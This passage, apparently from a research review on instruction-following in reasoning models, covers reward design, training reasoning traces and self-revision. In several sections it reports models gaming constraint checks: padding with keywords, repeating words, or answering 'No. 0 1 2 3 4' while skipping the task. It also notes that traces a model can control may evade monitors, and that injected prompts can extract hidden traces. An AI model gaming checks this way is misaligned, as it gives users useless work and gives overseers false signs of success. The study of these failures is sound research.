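| Before training | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.2 |
| Full method | 71.7 | 60.7 | 27.0 |
| Classifier scores everything, no program checks | 67.5 | 59.0 | 20.1 |
| Classifier gives 1 or 0 instead of a probability | 69.9 | 58.7 | 26.9 |
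| No step-by-step build-up of constraints | 67.7 | 57.7 | 25.1 |

Every removal lowered every score in the table. On IFEval, the differences are between 1.8 and 4.2 points, which are too small to be convincing individually with 541 prompts. The Collie result without program checks is more striking because the model scored five points lower than before training. A classifier trained on examples may misjudge requirements such as exact counts, and the model would then learn the classifier's mistakes.

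### Did the mixed-in problems preserve accuracy?

Mathematics and science problems make up 6,430 of the 20,000 training prompts, or about a third. Reasoning accuracy may have held up because the model kept training on these problems, but none of the ablations removes them to test this.

In VerIF, Peng and colleagues trained the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on about 22,000 constrained instructions without adding mathematics problems or a reward for correct results. Its IFEval score rose from 65.1% to 79.5% under the looser scoring that Ren and colleagues also use. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 90.0% on GSM8K but fell from 35.0% to 33.6% on the competition problems of Omni-MATH. Adding mathematics problems is therefore not necessary to prevent a large loss of mathematical ability. RL mainly makes some of the model's existing responses more likely, and rewards for formatting may leave most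 of its mathematical ability unchanged. Adding mathematics problems might still improve accuracy on hard problems by a point or two, and the two studies use different mathematics tests.

The mixed-in problems may do more for adherence than for accuracy. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, used RL to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about constraints before answering. They then varied the share of mathematics in the training set and averaged the results over seven instruction-following benchmarks:

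| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None, answers directly | 72.58 |
| None, prompted to reason first | 68.28 |
| Constrained instructions only | 64.81 |
| Mathematics only | 72.12 |
| Equal amounts of both | 73.44 |

Without mathematics, training made the model worse than the untrained version. Qin and colleagues explain that models asked to reason about an instruction tend to paraphrase it, while a mathematics problem forces them to work step by step. Training on mathematics alone did little more than undo the harm from prompted reasoning, and left the model slightly worse than the untrained model answering directly. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to with those of Fu and colleagues, who found that RL on mathematics lowered adherence or left it about the same.

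The gains were also small for a model that already reasoned. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average score rose from 65.73% to 66.35%; it gained over ten points on IFEval but lost nearly five on ComplexBench. On the unseen constraints of IFBench, the three 1.5B models improved by only 1.4 to 2.5 points. Qin and colleagues report that their method generalizes to mathematics, but half the training prompts were mathematics problems, so this result does not show whether constraint rewards are harmless.

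The direct test would be to repeat Ren and colleagues' training without the 6,430 problems and compare AIME scores. Testing the resulting models on MathIF would also help, because Ren and colleagues measure adherence on writing requests and correctness on unconstrained problems. A model could do well on both and still break a no-comma rule by writing "1,250" when a problem needs careful work.

### Constraints the model seldom satisfies

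A reward that adds up satisfied constraints gives easy and hard ones equal credit. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (Zhang, Yin et al., August 2026) found that this favours constraints the model can already meet. Training Qwen3-1.7B with a summed reward consistently improved results on easy constraint types, but results on some of the hardest barely changed.

They propose to weight each constraint by how rarely the current group of attempts satisfies it. With *K* attempts and *N* constraints, let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt *i* satisfies constraint *j*, let $n_j$ be the number of attempts that satisfy *j*, and let $m_{jk}$ be the number that satisfy both *j* and *k*. The reward is

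$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} M_{ij}\Big(1 - \frac{n_j}{K}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{|P_i|}\sum_{(j,k)\in P_i}\Big(1 - \frac{m_{jk}}{\min(n_j, n_k)}\Big)$$

where $P_i$ is the set of constraint pairs that attempt *i* satisfies and $\alpha$ is 2. The sum over pairs rewards combinations that the model can manage separately but seldom together.

Suppose a prompt bans commas and repeated words. Of 16 attempts, 13 avoid only commas, one avoids only repeated words, one avoids both and one avoids neither. The table compares the two rewards and the advantages that GRPO computes from them.

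| Attempt | Number | Summed reward | Advantage | Scarcity-aware reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas only | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| No repeated words only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | +0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | +2.83 | 1.50 | +3.74 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | −2.83 | 0 | −0.48 |

The attempt that satisfied only the hard constraint has an advantage of zero under the summed reward, so the model learns nothing from it. Training with the scarcity-aware reward makes that attempt more likely.

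Weighting doesn't help if none of the attempts satisfies the constraint, so Zhang and colleagues begin with a short round of SFT. For each constraint type that the model satisfies less than half the time, they collect up to 100 of its own successful responses. If necessary, they add a line to the prompt telling the model to focus on that constraint. About 900 examples are enough, and using more made the later RL less effective.

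The two steps together beat RL with a summed reward by an average of 4.5 points across IFEval, IFBench and a multi-turn benchmark. Qwen3-1.7B's strict hard accuracy on IFBench rose 9.2 points, from 35.1% to 44.3%, and the SFT round accounts for 4.1 of those points. One category of constraint stayed at zero in every version, probably because it includes very difficult requests, such as copying the text between two character positions.

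These results come from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they show little about reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues do not report mathematics accuracy or answer quality. Quality matters especially here because a model can most easily satisfy a ban on repeated words by writing almost nothing.

### Passing the checks without doing the task

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of a model that has learned to game the reward. The prompt is a mathematics problem about maximizing a flower shop's profit, and it also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords. The model's response only repeats the required words in bold and never attempts the problem. The program checks cannot penalize this.

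*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes four common forms of reward hacking: copying a placeholder such as "[name]" literally, filling a list with dummy entries, repeating a character or word to reach a required count, and copying section markers without writing the sections. It detects them by giving the model trip-wire prompts that invite these tricks and counting how often the responses match known patterns. The count does not affect the reward, so training cannot teach the model to avoid detection. However, this method will miss new tricks that don't match the known patterns.

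In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the gaming lowers answer quality. They used the prompts Ai2 released with IFBench to train Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with thinking on and off, and Tülu 3 8B. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request. The table gives averages over the five settings. CALIF is the researchers' own reward.

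| | Hard accuracy on IFBench (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| RL with program checks only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| RL with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

When models were trained with program checks alone, much of their gain in adherence came from doing the task less well. Answer quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts that the models had failed before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points on prompts that they passed both times. Quality dropped most on word-level constraints, where adherence had risen most. The average answer from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

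Reasoning seems to make models somewhat less likely to sacrifice the task to meet a constraint. Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on nine measures from three benchmarks that score content as well as format. After RL with program checks alone, Qwen3-4B improved on six of the nine with thinking on, but on only three with thinking off. Qwen3-1.7B improved on three with thinking on and none with it off. A model that can plan its answer may find a way to meet the constraint while still doing the task.

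The problem also occurs beyond small research models. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models from Ai2, before and after RL. In each pair, the RL version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The RL stage for these models included constraint rewards among other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request received a quality score of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

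### Putting the task back into the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scores general answer quality. A response that satisfies some constraints earns an extra point if its quality score is above a threshold and loses half a point if it is below. This restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score, to 31.6, but IFBench accuracy was 30%, so about three quarters of the original gain on unseen constraints disappeared. The run was also shorter than the 2,000 steps they call typical, which may explain part of the difference.

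CALIF avoids a second judge by measuring how natural the response would look if the prompt had no constraints. It computes $\ell$, the average log-probability per token that the original model gives the response when it sees only the request. A string of keywords, for example, would score low as an answer to a question about flowers. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, $\ell$ averaged −1.50 before training and −5.91 after RL with program checks alone, so a typical token's probability fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

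Rewarding a high $\ell$ directly fails, because repetitive text is highly predictable. When the researchers tried it, answers grew to 1,677 tokens and quality fell to 1.91. CALIF instead sets a lower limit $\ell_0$, taken from the original model's answer to the full prompt, and an upper limit $\ell_1$, taken from its answer to the request alone. If $r$ is the share of constraints satisfied, the reward is

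$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

This rule can still reward gaming. A keyword list that meets both of two constraints earns 1, while a sensible answer that meets one earns only 0.6. The bonus decides between responses that satisfy the same number of constraints. When every response in a group satisfies the same number, GRPO's scaling makes the bonus the entire training signal. This probably explains why the size of the bonus hardly mattered, with quality holding up at every value from 0.001 to 1. CALIF kept about 43% of the adherence gain from program checks alone, though some of the lost gain was presumably not worth keeping.

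Goldstein and colleagues include the task's content among the constraints. Each of their 34,258 training prompts asks for a document and lists what its sections must cover, and a language model checks those requirements alongside the formatting rules. An answer with perfect formatting and no content scores close to zero. They found that training on these prompts led to much less gaming than training on Ai2's set. However, the reward now depends on a judge, and theirs agreed only moderately with human annotators (F1 score of 0.73). Judges can also be gamed. When Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B to check every constraint, the reward rose faster than when they combined code with a judge, but the trained model scored lower on IFEval (81.7% compared with 84.5%).

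Mathematics problems with constraints should be easier to protect, because a program can check the answer as well as the format. A developer could multiply the two scores, so that a wrong answer, such as the flower-shop response, gets zero however well it obeys the instructions. But the model would rarely get a reward at first. Judging by its separate scores, R1-Distill-Llama-8B might get both the answer and the constraints right on about 8% of MathIF prompts. If that chance were the same on every prompt, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success about 74% of the time. In practice, the successes would cluster on the easy problems, and the model would learn little from the AIME problems, where adherence is weakest.

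## Fine-tuning the reasoning trace to follow instructions

Rewarding a model for meeting constraints on its final answer leaves it free to reason in any form. Some users also want the reasoning trace itself to follow an instruction, for example to be in Thai or to leave out a password. Reasoning models seldom follow such instructions without further training. Fine-tuning raised one model's success rate from 13% to 97%, with little effect on its math performance when its reasoning was unconstrained. It is less clear how much accuracy a model loses while following such an instruction, but in some experiments the loss was large.

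### Why a user might want this

One reason to make the reasoning trace follow instructions is to make it readable. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen et al., 2025) points out that users can check a model's reasoning only if they understand its language. A developer who processes traces with a program may need them in JSON, a structured text format, and a customer who pays per token may want them short.

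Another reason is privacy. A model that handles personal records tends to repeat names and passwords in its trace, even when the prompt forbids it. Even if the trace is hidden from users, an attacker can plant text in the prompt that makes the model copy its trace into the answer. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats privacy as a problem of instruction adherence. If a model follows instructions in general while it reasons, it should also follow an instruction to keep a password out of the trace.

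OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argues instead that a trace the model can control is weaker evidence for people monitoring its behaviour. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that this depends on the instruction. Models better at changing the style of their traces or adding text to them were mostly easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out of them were often harder to monitor.

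### How often traces follow instructions

ReasonIF, which Kwon and colleagues released in October 2025, has 300 prompts, each with one question and one instruction about the trace. The questions come from GSM8K, two American mathematics competitions (AMC and AIME), GPQA-Diamond and a set of school science questions. There are six types of instruction:

- reason only in a given language;
- stay below a word limit;
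- end the trace with a given disclaimer, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI";
- put the trace in JSON;
- use only capital letters;
- use no commas.

Six open models followed the instruction in 15.6% of their traces on average. When Kwon and colleagues asked the same models to write out their reasoning in the visible response and apply the instruction there, adherence rose to 57.3%. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, scored 25.0% in the trace and 78.7% in the response. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B managed JSON in 75% of its responses.

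Models probably get some of that 15.6% without trying to follow the instruction. Of the 52 prompts that specify a language, 14 specify English, which most models use by default. The word limit is set at a length that 20% of a model's traces would stay under anyway, so a model that ignores it would pass about 11 of the 53 prompts. Together, these are 25 of the 300 prompts, or 8%. In the released benchmark, the limits are based on traces from GPT-OSS-120B, which writes the shortest ones, so a wordier model that ignores the instructions would score closer to 5%.

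The finding that models follow trace instructions less often on harder problems rests on few data points. For each model, Kwon and colleagues correlated accuracy with trace adherence across five sources of questions, and the correlation averaged 0.78. With only five sources, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant, and only two of the six models reached that. All six correlations were positive, but this is weaker support than it seems because the models all answered the same prompts. If one source happened to get more of the easy language instructions, every model would have had higher trace adherence on it.

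As problems get harder, adherence seems to fall even faster in the response than in the reasoning trace. In the Qwen3 model, the gap between the two shrank from 69.8 points on GSM8K to 26.2 on AIME.

### Training on rewritten traces

Kwon and colleagues tried both giving the model a second turn after a failure and fine-tuning it on traces that follow instructions. For the fine-tuning, they collected GPT-OSS-20B's own traces on everyday requests and rewrote each one to follow an instruction. A script could capitalize letters, delete commas, add the JSON format or append the disclaimer. GPT-4o translated traces into other languages and shortened those with a word limit. After rewriting, 95% of the traces followed their instructions, though only 72% of those with a word limit did.

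| Training examples | Trace adherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 238 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 953 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

After fine-tuning on 238 examples, the model solved about 12 fewer problems out of 300, which could be chance. After 953 examples, it solved about 27 fewer, which is probably a real drop. Adherence improved unevenly. After 238 examples, the model used capitals correctly in 35% of cases, up from none, but it produced JSON in only 9% and followed word limits less often than before. Training on 953 examples raised adherence to word limits to 38%.

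Kwon and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting, since the training prompts were everyday requests and the test consists of mathematics and science. The instructions may also be responsible, because the researchers included them in the prompts when measuring accuracy. A word limit leaves the model less room to solve the problem, and an instruction to reason in Hindi makes it use a language it was probably trained on less. The model follows such instructions more often after fine-tuning, so they may lower its accuracy more.

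Qi and colleagues show that following an instruction can lower accuracy even without training. They began the trace with a first-person statement, written in the requested language, of the intent to think in that language, much like the first-person reminders of Wu and colleagues. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then reasoned in the requested language on 97.9% of AIME problems, up from 46.3%, but its accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Its GPQA accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.4%. The weights did not change, so overfitting cannot explain these losses.

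Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B version on 100 translated mathematics solutions in a single language. The share of traces in the right language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell on every test. Using 250 examples recovered very little of the lost accuracy.

Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) repeated Kwon and colleagues' fine-tuning on four open models and tested them on a different set of instructions about the reasoning trace. Adherence rose but stayed below 10%, and the effect on accuracy was mixed.

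### Training only on the corrections

When a model imitates a rewritten trace, it trains on every token, including the many that needed no correction. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, published a more selective method in November 2026. They also use it to teach a model to review its own drafts, but most of their experiments concern ReasonIF's six types of instruction. The method works as follows:

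1. The model receives a problem with an instruction about its reasoning, and writes a trace.
2. An editor finds the first place where the trace breaks the instruction. For simple rules, such as capitals or commas, the editor is a script. For languages and disclaimers, it is GPT-5.
3. The editor replaces as little text as possible at that place.
4. The model continues from the replacement, and the rest of the old trace is dropped.
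5. The editor checks the new text, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the output follows the instruction. If ten edits are not enough, the researchers discard the example.
6. The model trains to predict the replaced tokens.

Replacements average fewer than two tokens. Each starts with the first token that differs from the original trace. If the model would then write the same next token as before, the replacement grows one token at a time until the model's continuation changes.

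Let $s_k$ be the prompt and all the text before mistake *k*, let $y_k^{*}$ be the editor's replacement, and let $\pi$ be the probability that the model assigns to it. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{edit}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k}\big[-\log \pi(y_k^{*} \mid s_k)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over mistakes. If the model gives a one-token replacement a probability of 0.1%, the loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. Once training has raised the probability to 50%, the loss is 0.69. A second term, with equal weight, penalizes the model if its predictions for the text between edits move away from those of the original model. This penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

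Yakovleva and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt that asks for reasoning in Chinese and an answer in English. The model starts to reason in English, which violates the instruction, so the editor replaces the opening with Chinese and the model continues. The editor repeats this until the model keeps reasoning in Chinese without further edits. The model then writes the answer in Chinese as well, so the editor makes one last edit to switch it to English. The finished output may be thousands of tokens long, but only the few tokens the editor inserted serve as corrections.

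Such a small number of tokens can be enough because models often stop following trace instructions at the very start. Van Deventer and colleagues found that most of these failures begin with the first words of the trace, where models tend to use the same stock phrases whatever the prompt asks for.

The method has two versions. In the offline version, the researchers edit the original model's traces once and train the model on this fixed set. In the online version, the model keeps writing new traces during training, so the edits correct the mistakes it still makes.

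### Six systems compared

Yakovleva and colleagues compared both versions on Qwen3-32B with the untrained model and three other kinds of training. The first is SFT on the offline version's edited traces, but with every token as a target. The second is SFT on GPT-5's responses to the same tasks, and the third is GRPO with a reward for traces that follow the instruction. All figures are percentages, and those for trained models are averages over three training runs.

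| System | ReasonIF | New prompts | Unseen instructions | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on own edited traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5 responses | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Online edits | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

The first three columns give the share of traces that followed the instruction. The unseen instructions require a particular structure, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad-level math problems, and the prompts in this test contained no instruction about the reasoning.

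Online edits gave the highest adherence on ReasonIF and lowered the IMO-AnswerBench score by two points, or about eight problems, which could be chance. Offline edits lowered the score by four points, and imitating GPT-5 lowered it by 18, or about 72 problems. In a second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, online edits raised adherence on ReasonIF from 8% to 96%, but Yakovleva and colleagues did not test this model on mathematics.

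GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Qwen3-32B never put its trace in JSON before training, and it still never did after GRPO in any of the three runs. Its adherence to the capitals instruction averaged 38% after GRPO but varied widely between runs, presumably because only some runs produced early successes to reinforce. In Nemotron, GRPO raised overall adherence to only 13%. Edits avoid this problem because the editor supplies the right token even if the model would never have written it.

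The mathematics scores show that training on edits did little harm to the model's ordinary reasoning. The researchers removed the instructions for this test, so the scores do not measure the model's accuracy when a user asks it to reason in Chinese or in few words. When there is a word limit, the editor stops the reasoning at the limit and starts the answer, so a model trained this way may answer hard problems before it has solved them. The results of Kwon and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy could be substantial.

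### Why imitating GPT-5 costs more

Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the 18-point loss to a mismatch between GPT-5's reasoning and Qwen3's. When Qwen3 imitates a complete GPT-5 response, it learns to follow the instruction but also picks up GPT-5's phrasing and way of solving problems, which may displace habits its accuracy depends on. The model trained on its own edited traces supports this explanation, since it also imitated whole traces but lost no accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench.

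But that model's adherence was only 40%. Suppose a trace has 5,000 tokens and the editor changed ten of them. If every token counts equally, the corrections make up 0.2% of the training signal, and the rest teaches the model to write what it would have written anyway. Edit-based training gives the corrections half the total weight, which is 250 times as much.

The comparison with GPT-5 is limited because the GPT-5 text was probably a tidier account of the solution, without the false starts and checks of a real reasoning trace. Kwon and colleagues noted in October 2025 that providers of closed models generally did not release raw traces. Training on such tidy accounts could lower accuracy on olympiad problems whichever model wrote them.

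The KL penalties also differed. The penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on reasoning traces in the edit-based methods, and on a separate set of general instructions in the GPT-5 imitation. Part of the protection may therefore come from the penalty rather than the short corrections. Yakovleva and colleagues trained an offline model without the penalty, but they report only its adherence, not its mathematics score.

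### Why offline edits transfer better

Training on offline edits scored 68% on the unseen instructions, compared with 34% for online edits, although online edits did better on the training instructions. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that online training becomes too specialized. Once the model has stopped making its most common mistakes, the new edits concentrate on the remaining violations of the six training instructions. The offline set covers the full range of the original model's mistakes, which may teach a more general habit of starting the trace as the prompt asks.

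This is plausible but untested, and the same study offers other explanations. Without the KL penalty, the offline model scored only 30% on unseen instructions, about the same as the online model with the penalty, but its ReasonIF score hardly changed (85% compared with 87%). Staying close to the original model therefore seems to matter for transfer, and the online model may have moved further from it.

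The methods also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The researchers gradually reduced it in offline training but kept it constant in online training and GRPO. The two methods with a constant rate scored 34% and 30% on unseen instructions, and their scores varied by nine or ten points between runs, compared with less than one point for offline edits. Repeating the online training with a falling learning rate would show how much of the gap comes from the edits themselves.

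### Separate weights for the trace and the answer

Puerto and colleagues (February 2026, revised August 2026) found that training the trace to follow instructions can make the answer worse. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original model unchanged. To make the training examples, they took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to GSM8K problems and had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite the traces to follow instructions about format, style or type of reasoning, such as using a bullet-point plan or the voice of Albert Einstein.

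Eighteen adapters were trained for each of six models, with different settings and data mixtures. For Qwen3-8B, the adapter with the best trace adherence raised the share of MathIF constraints satisfied in the trace from 36.7% to 61.8%, but lowered the share satisfied in the answer from 59.9% to 37.0%.

Staged Decoding uses two adapters in turn. The model writes the reasoning trace with the adapter that was best for traces. At the closing marker, the software pauses the model, loads the adapter that was best for answers, and resumes it. In a speed test, the swap took about 13 milliseconds.

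The table compares the untrained models with Staged Decoding on MathIF, excluding its GSM8K problems. The adherence columns give the percentage of constraints satisfied, and the last column gives the percentage of correct results.

| Model | Trace adherence | Answer adherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.2 → 41.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 28.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.4 → 51.6 | 63.6 → 72.5 | 40.8 → 21.8 |
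| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 → 62.0 | 59.9 → 76.4 | 41.0 → 22.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2 → 53.1 | 73.0 → 82.6 | 45.0 → 28.0 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 30.3 → 45.4 | 38.8 → 45.7 | 34.9 → 19.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 34.5 → 45.9 | 79.1 → 66.2 | 40.7 → 25.8 |

On average, the share of constraints satisfied rose by 15.7 points in the traces and 5.8 points in the answers. Correctness fell by 16.3 points, so the models produced about two fifths fewer correct results.

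The gain in answer adherence is also uncertain. On IFEval, answer adherence fell in all six models, by 7.8 points on average. The rise on MathIF may come partly from models giving final answers where they previously gave none. Qwen3-1.7B gave no final answer to 28 of the 332 MathIF prompts before training and to three with Staged Decoding, a difference large enough to account for its entire six-point gain.

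Puerto and colleagues attribute the loss of correctness mainly to an inherent trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, though they acknowledge that their small training set may have caused overfitting. The training data seem a more likely cause than they allow. They trained the adapters on another model's solutions to primary-school problems and tested them on harder mathematics. The model may have learned to reason too briefly, or to imitate a style that does not suit it, as Qwen3-32B may have done with GPT-5's. The loss comes from the trace adapter, because Qwen3-8B's correctness stayed at 41.0% with the answer adapter alone. Testing the trained models on the same problems without constraints would show whether the training damaged their reasoning or the constraints interfered with it.

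The results for privacy were better, even though the training examples contained no privacy instructions. In one test, the model receives confidential information that it may reveal only to users with the right password, and it must not repeat the password. Qwen3-14B's privacy score, the share of secrets that it did not leak, rose from 41.2% to 93.1%. It also gave the information to users with the right password more often than before. Across all six models, the average gain was 21.7 points on this test and 22.7 on PEEP, a set of chatbot conversations that contain personal details. However, Qwen3-1.7B's score on the password test fell from 42.1% to 22.6%.

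The gains on PEEP come almost entirely from the trace. In five of the six models, the final answers leaked more personal details than before, and in Phi-4 14B the privacy score for answers fell from 96.6% to 81.9%. A user who sees only the answer would therefore often have less privacy, unless an attacker extracts the trace. When Puerto and colleagues simulated such an attack, the answers leaked significantly less in three models and significantly more in Phi-4 14B, with no clear change in the other two.

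## Having the model check and revise its work

A model that can follow instructions about its reasoning can also follow a procedure, such as drafting an answer, checking it and fixing any errors. Checking is often easier than getting an answer right the first time. For example, a model instructed not to use commas only has to scan its draft to find the one in "1,250". The model can look for violations itself, or a program or second model can check the answer and report a failure back to the first model.

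Either way, a second pass can do harm. Suppose a share *c* of first drafts satisfy every constraint. The check catches a share *d* of the faulty drafts, and revision repairs a share *s* of those. The check also raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the good drafts, and revision spoils a share *b* of those. Hard accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-c)\,d\,s - c\,f\,b$$

If 80% of drafts are good, *d* is 50%, *s* is 60%, *f* is 10% and *b* is 30%, the second pass gains 6 points and loses 2.4. At the same rates, a model with 95% good drafts gains 1.5 points and loses 2.85, so it would do better to stop after the first draft.

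### Self-reflection

Alongside their gates, Li and colleagues tested a method they call self-reflection. The model reasons and answers, then runs again to judge its reasoning and answer. It keeps the answer if it finds it acceptable and otherwise writes a new one. The table shows the percentage of IFEval constraints that six of the models satisfied.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, then self-reflection |
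|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 35.9 | 31.6 | 26.6 |

Self-reflection was the best of the four methods for seven models. It also beat both always reasoning and never reasoning for six of the 13 models, while the classifier gate did so for only two. The weakest models did worse with self-reflection than with plain reasoning, probably because they are poor at criticizing their own work. The researchers didn't test reflection after a direct answer, so the table doesn't show whether the initial reasoning contributed to the gains.

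On ComplexBench, self-reflection lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models. Model weakness cannot explain all of these drops, because DeepSeek-V3 gained 4.0 points on IFEval but lost 5.9 on ComplexBench. ComplexBench prompts have about four constraints each, so a rewrite that fixes one has more chances to break another. The benchmark also marks a constraint as failed if it depends on one that failed, so a model can lose several points from a single new mistake. Li and colleagues recommend self-reflection only for simpler instructions, and it always requires a second run of the model.

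They measured adherence only. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) measured how a second look affects correctness, using five models and problems without added formatting constraints. The second look helped most on SAT problems, which ask for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. On these problems, the second look removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases.

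Models change more of their right answers to wrong ones when checking is harder. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Its accuracy only fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, but it had lost more than a third of its original right answers. Averaged over the five models, accuracy still rose on every benchmark, so rechecking doesn't generally reduce accuracy. But these models were reconsidering their results. A model that rewrites a solution to meet a word limit might drop a step or change the result, and neither study tested this.

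### Feedback from an outside checker

Kwon and colleagues gave reasoning models a second turn on ReasonIF, their test of whether models follow instructions about the reasoning trace. If a program found that a trace broke its instruction, the model received the question, its old trace and a message that the trace had not followed the instructions. The message didn't name the violation, but each prompt had only one instruction about the trace.

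The second turn raised average trace adherence by 16.6 points from 15.6%, fixing about a fifth of the failures. Adherence rose by 23.7 points in DeepSeek-R1 but stayed below 45% in all six models. The score could not fall, because traces that passed the first time did not get a second turn.

Some of the gain may not come from following instructions. Kwon and colleagues warn that models often reason for less time in the second turn, perhaps because they are reasoning about the whole conversation, and a shorter trace can meet a word limit without the model trying to. Adherence to word limits improved especially strongly. These limits appear in 53 of the 300 prompts, so they could account for up to 17.7 points of the gain, although the other instruction types probably contributed too.

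The models also solved more problems in the second turn, even though the feedback was not about their answers. Kwon and colleagues suggest that partial progress in the earlier trace helped. A second attempt would also help a model that had run out of tokens the first time. This fix is one of the few whose effect on correctness under constraints has been measured.

More specific feedback can help more. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of over 700 Chinese prompts. After each answer, a checker lists the unmet requirements and the model tries again. The figures are hard accuracy in percent.

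| Model | First answer | After one round of feedback | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 58.3 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 48.2 | 61.3 | 69.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9 | 57.3 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.6 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 31.5 | 47.3 | 55.8 |

Claude with thinking led Claude without it by 12.3 points on the first answer but by only 3.6 after two rounds of feedback, and DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly behind V3. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that feedback partly substitutes for reasoning. They also found that R1's answers sometimes departed from its own correct reasoning. For a dish that needed a three-word name, R1 chose "Steamed Bass Fish" in its trace but answered "Steamed Fish". Checking a draft in the trace doesn't help if the model then writes something else. The benchmark measures only whether answers meet the requirements,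 so the effect on reasoning accuracy is unknown.

*Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026) compared specific feedback with a generic request to try again, using small Qwen-family models and 329 Chinese prompts. On 170 prompts, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B satisfied every request the checker had identified. A generic message to answer again and meet all the requirements fixed 16 answers and spoiled 10, a difference that could be chance. When the checker named the failed requests and their targets, the model fixed 53 and spoiled six. Naming the failures probably helped, but this version also controlled answer length as the model wrote, so the message may not explain all of the improvement.

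False alarms led the model to spoil some acceptable answers. The program sent back only answers that it had failed, so the 10 answers spoiled by the generic message must have been acceptable before revision under the corrected checker that Yuan later used for scoring. An audit of 94 structural violations reported by the original checker, such as a wrong number of list items, found that it had measured the answer wrongly in 49 of them.

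Rewriting also damaged the content. Two 7B models, one of them the reasoning model, wrote 60 answers, and AI annotators judged 57 of them usable. Only 36 were usable after a full rewrite, and 45 after the model changed just the failing part. The reasoning model took 43% longer per answer on average. In three cases, it ran out of tokens while reasoning about requests that conflicted or were hard to satisfy, and gave no answer.

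### Teaching a model to review its drafts

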